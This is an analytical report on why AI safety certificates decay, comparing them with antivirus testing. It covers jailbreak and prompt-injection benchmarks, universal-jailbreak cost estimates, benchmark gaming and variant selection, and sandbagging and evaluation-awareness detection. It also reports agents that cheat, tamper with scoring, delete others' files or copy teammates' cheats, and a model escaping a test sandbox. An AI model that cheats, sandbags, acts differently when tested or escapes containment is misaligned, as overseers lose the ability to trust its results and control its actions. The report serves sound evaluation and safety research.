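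The judge made a lot of mistakes, which makes the size of the fall uncertain. On a check set of 921 items, rewritten with the same techniques, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers as safe and marked 29.7% of the safe answers as unsafe. If *u* is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge would report:

reported unsafe share = 0.829*u* + 0.297(1 − *u*)

A model that never gave an unsafe answer would therefore score only about 70% under attack, and the reported average of 60% would mean that about 81% of answers were actually safe. This correction is rough because the judge's error rates probably vary from model to model. But the average score on plain prompts was above 70%, so the judge must wrongly mark fewer safe answers as unsafe there, and some of the 20-point fall under attack may come from the judge's errors. Goel and colleagues say they would not accept this accuracy in version 1.0.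 They used the judge because its scores were stable and because they compare each model with a reference model scored by the same judge.

The average also hides large differences between the techniques. The two strongest lowered scores a great deal, while the weakest had almost no effect. Because the average weights them equally, adding weak attacks to the test makes every model look safer. Nearly every technique cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. An attacker who tried each technique on a chosen model and kept the best one would do much better than the average suggests, without having to invent a new technique.

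These are still the latest scores. For version 0.7, MLCommons (2026) published a way of classifying attacks in February and said that it was not a benchmark release. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by the start of December. The scores also leave out the best-known commercial chatbots, because MLCommons tests only open-weight models while a benchmark is in development. It also withholds the models' names during that period.

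### When the attacker can respond

Each MLCommons attack is a single message. In a conversation, an attacker can read the model's first answer before writing the next message. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared single-message and conversational attacks on 15 models in 2026.

| Model | Attack success rate, one message | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
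| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Someone choosing between these two models based on the first column would find either one much easier to break than expected. Attacks on some other models succeeded less often in conversation. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower. Real attackers can use whichever approach works, so the higher of a model's two rates is the better guide to how vulnerable it is.

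*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Commercial systems usually combine several defences, so they could hold up better than a single published one, and the 2026 results suggest that some do.

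### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. It looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many harmful requests. The Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that its testers had found one for every system they had tried. Because every system would have failed a pass-or-fail test, the Institute compares them by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

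The testers needed ten minutes to get one model to answer forbidden questions about biological weapons and similar dangers, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. Davies (2025) gives more of the team's figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
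| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row matters most for certificates because it shows that a model can have some of the world's best defences on biology and still be broken within minutes on another subject. A single grade for "safeguards" would therefore mislead buyers. The Institute attributes such differences to how much each company has invested in defences, which often cover only certain subjects. In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. A model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them.

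The fortyfold increase in the first row is real progress, but part of it arose because the testers found and applied someone else's published attack on the earlier model, whereas they had to develop a new one for the later model. The ten minutes for the earlier model exclude the time the inventor spent developing the attack. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might also need only minutes, unless the developer had fixed the weakness.

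Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The testers get better with practice, and he says that they have developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. A safeguard that took them seven hours to break in 2025 may therefore be stronger than one that would have taken them seven hours in 2023. The Institute also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

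Later results do not continue the upward trend. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version, so the result applies to the earlier safeguards. Because cybersecurity and biology are different tests, this result is not evidence that safeguards have weakened since 2025.

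The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard may also become a poor measure of its protection, because attackers can automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Safeguards that held

FAR.AI, the research group behind the AI Security Leaderboard, estimated the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The estimates assume an attacker with the same toolkit. The results below come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

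| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The last two results are less bleak than those for the published defences. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards withstood attacks that broke two other leading models for the price of a dinner or a cheap flight. Some of the successful attacks needed only known techniques that a person could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI argues that the developers with weaker safeguards could close the gap by adopting defences their competitors already use.

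The $14,000 is a minimum for this toolkit, but a different approach might cost less. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker. When it allowed for an expert who learns from what works, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold for some models.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own safety testing, describes several rounds in which the UK Institute attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

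These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. The Institute's testers had help that real attackers would not have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. This let them see why an attempt had failed and correct it. Before the model launched, OpenAI also fixed the jailbreaks the testers reported. In the earlier model of decay, FAR.AI's test mostly measures *k*, protection against familiar kinds of attack. The Institute's test comes closer to measuring *n*, protection against unfamiliar ones, but probably understates it for ordinary attackers.

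Anthropic also reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The word "critical" matters because people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A certificate that promised resistance to jailbreaks would need a definition that both sides had accepted beforehand, such as FAR.AI's three-quarters rule.

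Strong safeguards can also block more harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepts that its filters will block some legitimate cybersecurity work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and that this can get in the way of ordinary users. The dollar cost of breaking a model doesn't measure these effects on legitimate use.

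The trade-off also appears within a single model. In OpenAI's tests of biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the score for avoiding unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. These scores cover only the models' own refusals, before any filter acts.

### What a 1% success rate means for a persistent attacker

Under the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts.

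| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If a safeguard cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This slows someone typing by hand but may hardly slow someone who automates the attempts. Goel and colleagues decline to treat their benchmark score as a measure of risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

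Real attempts are seldom independent, because a message that failed once will often fail again for the same reason. If a tenth of attackers use a technique that works 10% of the time, and the rest use one that never works, the average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

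Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the attacker has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Attackers also learn from one another. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other people's first attempts may work, whatever the average success rate was before.

Developers can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. OpenAI's monitoring can lead to a review of an account, tighter blocking, or a ban. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed attempt gets the account banned. The attacker continues until one or the other happens, so the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

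*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

With *p* at 1% and *b* at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, down from 63%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts can raise that to about 62%. Banning accounts doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed, so its value depends on how hard it is to get another account. Identity checks make this harder, and OpenAI requires them for access to its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run a private copy, so the developer has no account to ban.

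OpenAI also argues that one successful jailbreak is not enough to cause serious harm. A major cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially with the number of exchanges. For example, if every exchange had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, an attacker would get through 100 exchanges only about 0.6% of the time.

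This is a good argument against one-off jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak can work at every step. In internal testing, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on hacking tasks that could take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak, so the attack had not made it less capable. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%. That is far more than the independent 5% chance would allow, which suggests that an attack that gets past the safeguards once is likely to do so again.

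After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none of the tasks. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop the next attack, because OpenAI designed the repair with the earlier attack in mind.

### Old attacks on new models, and new attacks on old ones

Attacking an unchanged safeguard with methods developed later, known as a frozen-product test, would measure certificate decay most directly. There is little published evidence of this kind for AI, and developers more often run old attacks on new models.

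OpenAI does this for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as the output of another program. The scores below show how well successive models resisted known attacks, where 1 is perfect. The second column uses stronger versions of the attacks.

| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
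| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Known attacks lost most of their effectiveness within a few versions. Similarly, antivirus vendors consistently passed tests on the WildList, whose viruses they already had. The strongest models have perfect scores in the first column, so this test can no longer distinguish between them.

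In another OpenAI test, simulated attackers probe the model and adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The comparison with the known-attack scores is imperfect because this test covers jailbreaks instead of prompt injections and leaves out the other safeguards around the model. Still, a buyer who saw only the known-attack scores would probably expect more progress than the adaptive test showed.

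OpenAI used both approaches on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked, and it attacked the model with its latest automated tools. It reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reruns don't measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist the newer tools, which someone still relying on an older certificate would need to know.

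Adaptive attacks on published defences give some evidence of decay, since the attacks are newer than the defences. But the attackers also had more resources than the original testers and tailored their attacks to each defence, so their success doesn't distinguish protection the defences lost over time from protection they never provided.

Open-weight models would allow a cleaner experiment because a downloaded copy does not change. MLCommons could attack the same 39 models every year with that year's techniques and score the results with the same judge, so any fall in the scores would come from the attacks. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because they do not know which models MLCommons tested.

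Commercial models are harder to keep unchanged because the developer controls the only copies. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The "GPT-5.5" in a July 2026 comparison may therefore not be exactly the model that testers examined at launch.

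## Can AI developers, or the models themselves, perform for the test?

Fixed and adaptive tests both assume that testers examine the model customers will get, and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Developers can violate the first assumption by submitting a different version, as Qihoo 360 did with its antivirus software. The second assumption is also in doubt for AI, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Tencent's product also treated the testers' programs differently, but only because Tencent had given it a list of the programs' names. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

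### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can score well on them without being better at similar questions. This can happen even when developers are honest, because people copy published benchmarks across websites and developers can miss copies when they clean their data.

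Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so testers have to send the questions there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena, a popular website for ranking chatbots, can collect every prompt the site's users send to those models.

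Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. The scores measure what visitors like, not safety. Visitors' new questions should make the test harder to prepare for, but Singh and colleagues found that some prompts recur from month to month, word for word or nearly so.

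Singh and colleagues then trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling the site's, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for this kind of test, but weaker evidence of how much they would gain on the real leaderboard.

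An AI agent may also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates.

### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena also lets developers test models privately before release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could release the variant with the highest score, and the public would never see the other scores.

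Part of the winner's lead would be luck. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that chance can explain the difference, since each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that chance.

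The less precise the scores are, the larger the gain. When identical copies are tested, the highest score will on average be too high by about 0.56 standard errors with two copies, 1.54 with ten and 2.0 with 27. The margins on Cohere's two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, when each score would be more precise. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave about 50 points for 20 variants, but it included real differences between the variants, and LMArena says they chose the size of those differences arbitrarily.

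Luck affects a model's score less as new votes arrive. If a developer tested more than ten models at once, LMArena plans to mark the score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 votes cast after release. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying its policy has been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself had nine models tested before release.

Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the variant whose style voters prefer. Cohere also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena thinks its site should help developers find their best models, which is reasonable for a site that measures preferences. But the software developer Simon Willison complains that LMArena's first replies did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped the public judge how well developers were doing.

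Selecting among model variants would matter more for a safety certificate with a pass mark. If each variant has a 20% chance of passing and the results are independent, a developer that privately tests ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass. If the variants are equally safe, one that passed would still have only a 20% chance of passing a second test with new questions.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

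In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, but the version people could download was different. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer, had more formatting and often included emoticons.

LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also updated its policies. Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

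The public got a different version from the one that produced the result, as with Qihoo 360's special configuration. Each company could also point to a disclosure, which for Meta was the word "Experimental" in its entry's name.

But Meta may not have broken any rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. The consequences were also milder. Llama 4's users had, at worst, a less likeable chatbot than the score suggested, whereas Qihoo's customers had weaker protection than the certificates implied. Meta's result was also easy to check, because LMArena could add the public version to its site, while the antivirus laboratories had to investigate Qihoo. A similar switch would be harder to prove with a commercial model that runs only on its developer's computers, because testers can't download it.

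### Looking for gaming in the answers

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is about detecting such switches, and other kinds of gaming, from a model's answers. It collects the answers of 192 models to eight public safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the paper on its website, and two of the four authors work there.

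They used a statistical method from exam design. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 2, the chance is 88% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 12% for a model one unit below it. A model that keeps failing easy questions while passing hard ones therefore has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal.

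A developer could raise its model's average score across the eight benchmarks simply by making it refuse more of everything. Five of the benchmarks mainly reward refusing harmful requests, and only one mainly tests whether models refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on the one that penalises unnecessary refusals (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). Antivirus testers count false alarms separately because a product could likewise raise its detection rate by flagging more files.

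Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tried to detect *sandbagging*. The word usually means deliberately doing badly on a test, but they use it more broadly, for a model that changes its behaviour because of the test. They created examples by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible.

| When the model became more cautious | Share of runs the pattern check flagged |
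|---|---|
| Only on its weakest subject | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

The check did badly in the last case because a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary, more cautious model. A comparison with the model's earlier results caught 84% of those runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of runs in every case.

The pattern check also flags 10% of genuine models. If five of 100 models were sandbagging on particular subjects, it would flag four or five of them and nine or ten of the others, so certifiers should investigate a flagged model rather than fail it. The researchers made the sandbagging models themselves with simple instructions, and did not catch any developer or model gaming a benchmark in practice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this kind of sandbagging "naive", and a model trained to evade the checks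 might pass them.

A separate AISI exercise studied models that hide their abilities, which matters when a certificate states that a model lacks a dangerous skill. According to AISI, one team made models that underperformed on purpose, and another tried ten ways to detect them. Rewording the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that training the model on a single correct example consistently revealed it, but this sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The method also requires permission to train the model, which an outside certifier may not have.

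### How to measure evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Many clues can reveal a test. AISI (2026) reported in April that an AI agent in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) had worked out which organisation was running it.

Researchers can ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, or look for remarks about tests in its written reasoning. The two methods can give very different results. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model called essentially every episode a test when asked, but its reasoning included such remarks in only 6 to 23% of episodes when it was not asked.

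Asking a model whether it is being tested can suggest the idea to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test while doing the original task. Reading the model's reasoning misses any recognition it doesn't write down. The researchers therefore trained a model to produce a marker when it recognised a test, so they could see on which prompts this happened. They can use such a model to find out which measures of awareness work, but not how often commercial models recognise tests.

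### When recognition changes the result

A model can recognise every test and still behave the same way. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which it thinks it is in a test, and *s* the same share in ordinary use. Let *x* be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *y* the rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between tests and ordinary use, the test will understate misbehaviour in ordinary use by:

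(*r* − *s*)(*y* − *x*)

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of tests as tests but also classifies 10% of ordinary tasks as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 6% of the rest. Its misbehaviour rate will be 1.5% in tests and 5.5% in ordinary use. If it misbehaved equally often in both classes, there would be no gap, however good it was at recognising tests.

To estimate *x* and *y*, researchers have to change the model's awareness that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Sorting test runs by whether the model mentioned a test isn't enough, because the tasks it recognises as tests may also be easier or more obviously dangerous.

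*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data each part handles) to its Python programs during evaluations but not in ordinary use. When they steered the model towards treating its situation as ordinary use, it behaved less as it did in evaluations. This showed that changing a model's awareness can change its behaviour, but the researchers had built that connection into the model. The paper also cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

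Not every model behaves well when tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had broken the rules, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not told any of them to cheat. It used an AI monitor to find the violations, and says its figures are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

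### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or does something it has no permission to do. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

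| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last three models are all Google's, so a certificate for one of a company's models would be little evidence about another. The figures are also averages over the 25 scenarios. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a great deal to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

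The worst score is easier to interpret than the best. Gemini 3.8 Flash plainly cheats, at least on tasks like these. GPT-6.2 Astra may be honest, or it may have behaved better because it recognised the scenarios as tests. The overall rate is the same either way, so to tell them apart Gray Swan would have to run the same scenarios without the signs of a test, or directly change the model's awareness of being tested. I see no reason to assume the second explanation, but a certificate based on the score alone would not rule it out.

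### What a tester can check

A certifier can at least check that customers are getting the model it certified. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded models' answers to 500 selected questions, put the same questions to 16 online services later, and matched each service to the model whose earlier answers were most like its own. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The certifier first has to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary, since a service does not always answer the same question the same way. A match is evidence that the model still behaves as it did, but not proof that its weights are identical.

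The certificate should also list which safeguards were on during testing. AISI states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it tested the models' hacking skills with the cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results do not apply when the safeguards are on, as they are for the public.

Checking behaviour in ordinary use is harder. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. They are still useful for finding problems that a test didn't cover.

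Estimating how often a model cheats in ordinary use requires reviewing a random sample of ordinary tasks. If reviewers found no cheating in about 375 tasks, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.8%, provided they would have noticed every case. But ordinary tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, so a low rate in the sample would not confirm the test result. A fairer comparison would put tasks like those in Gray Swan's scenarios into a customer's normal workflow, with nothing to mark them as a test.

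The sample also has to include the ways customers use the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A model could therefore pass a test on its own and cheat often as part of a team, even if it never recognised that it was being tested.

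## Where does the comparison with anti-malware testing break down?

Some AI companies have prepared for tests much as antivirus vendors did, but AI safeguards face different attackers, and their failures cause a different kind of damage. Some of these differences make AI certificates decay faster than antivirus certificates, some make them decay more slowly, and others only make the decay harder to detect.

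### When the user is the attacker

Malware usually comes from a stranger, whereas a jailbreak often comes from the user. A computer's owner wants the antivirus product to work, installs its updates and may complain when something gets through. Someone who has persuaded a chatbot to help with a crime will not report the fault, and the likely victims may never have used the chatbot. Unreported attacks can keep working for longer, so this difference speeds up the decay of an AI's safety certification.

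Developers who run models on their own servers can partly make up for this, because attackers have to send them every attempt. The developers can study these attempts and ban the accounts. A malware writer, by contrast, can buy an antivirus product and test new programs on it in private, at least against the parts that work offline. Attackers can also practise in private on open-weight models, so certificates for those models should decay faster.

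The antivirus comparison fits the part of an AI agent's certificate that covers prompt injection better than it fits a certificate about chatbot misuse. Prompt injection, like malware, comes from a third party, and the user wants the agent to resist it.

### Averages and rare disasters

A missed piece of malware typically infects one machine, although ransomware can spread from there and shut down a hospital. Most successful jailbreaks do less damage than that, but a few could help someone make a biological weapon. An average failure rate doesn't reflect this difference. In the invented example below, two chatbots each receive 10,000 harmful requests, and one of those requests could do a million times as much harm as any of the others.

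| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor requests blocked | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of blocking the grave request | 90% | 99% |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harm (one minor misuse = 1) | about 100,100 | about 11,000 |

Chatbot B lets through ten times as many attacks as A, but its expected harm is about a ninth of A's. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly argues on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that no organisation can defend everything, so each needs a "hierarchy of harm".

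Grave misuse is also too rare for anyone to estimate its frequency from experience. Antivirus vendors regularly learn about malware they missed, whereas an AI developer might see no sign that a safeguard against biological misuse had weakened until someone exploited it. A decline in protection may therefore go unnoticed for longer, and even a small decline matters, although protection does not necessarily decline faster.

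### Repairing a model after release

A developer can repair a hosted model within hours by changing the model or its filters for every user at once. Antivirus vendors can do this with cloud look-up, but their other updates have to reach each computer. Central repair slows decay, but each repair takes the product further from the certified version.

Open-weight models are the clearest case in which an AI certificate decays faster than an antivirus certificate, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the old one will keep it and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

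The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, before releasing it. UK and US government institutes had found that the safeguards on its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not block requests to develop cyberattacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the simulated tasks on which the model practised (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

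| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what open models could do in cyberattacks. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check those figures until Moonshot published the weights.

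Removing knowledge should last better than training a model to refuse, because no rewording of a request can bring out a skill the model never learned. But someone with the weights could try to teach it the missing material. Removing knowledge may also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding them.

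### Deciding what was harmful

Testers can usually settle whether a file is malicious by running it and watching what it does. Some files are hard to classify, like the browser toolbars in the Montréal trial, but this problem is much more common with a chatbot's answers. The same explanation of how a poison works could help a nurse or a murderer, and testers can't tell which from the text alone. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked 100 of the company's products to find their weaknesses and listed eight lessons. One lesson, reproduced in *On Generative AI Security* (Schneier, 2025), was that such harms are pervasive but "difficult to measure".

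Uncertain judgements can hide a safeguard's decay, although they do not weaken the safeguard itself. If a judge's mistakes shift a score by several points from one test to the next, nobody will notice a real fall of two points. Uncertain judgements can also make an unchanged product seem to decay, because its score will fall if the certifier adopts a stricter definition of harm.

Hacking skill is easier to judge than whether a model's answers are acceptable, because testers can check whether an attack worked. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and recorded how far it got with each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. A certificate about what a model can do can therefore use more reliable measurements than one about the acceptability of its answers.

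### Who sees the attacks?

Antivirus products on millions of computers report what they find, and vendors share samples with one another and with testers. AI developers may see even more, since every conversation with a hosted model passes through their servers, but they publish little of it. Public records of AI incidents are thin by comparison. For example, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how the model got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. Such entries don't show how many similar tests ended without trouble.

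Without better data, an outside certifier cannot estimate *q*, the share of current attacks that a test set does not represent. The developer may still maintain protection if it uses its private data well, but the certifier's test set can become outdated without anyone outside the company knowing.

The contrast is one of degree, because antivirus vendors also keep much of their data private. Martin says that even in cybersecurity, measurements of what works are "very, very hard to come by".

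### HAWK and sudden jumps in ability

Certificates are easier to manage when attackers improve gradually, but attackers' abilities can also jump. In cryptography, for example, digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard. After two years of expert review, it reached the third round of the selection process on 14 May 2026, as NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) records. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

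HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The scheme starts with a simple lattice and disguises it, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, but had not found one that worked against HAWK, which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then did. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a key of size *n* by solving a standard problem, finding the shortest step between lattice points, in only *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512.

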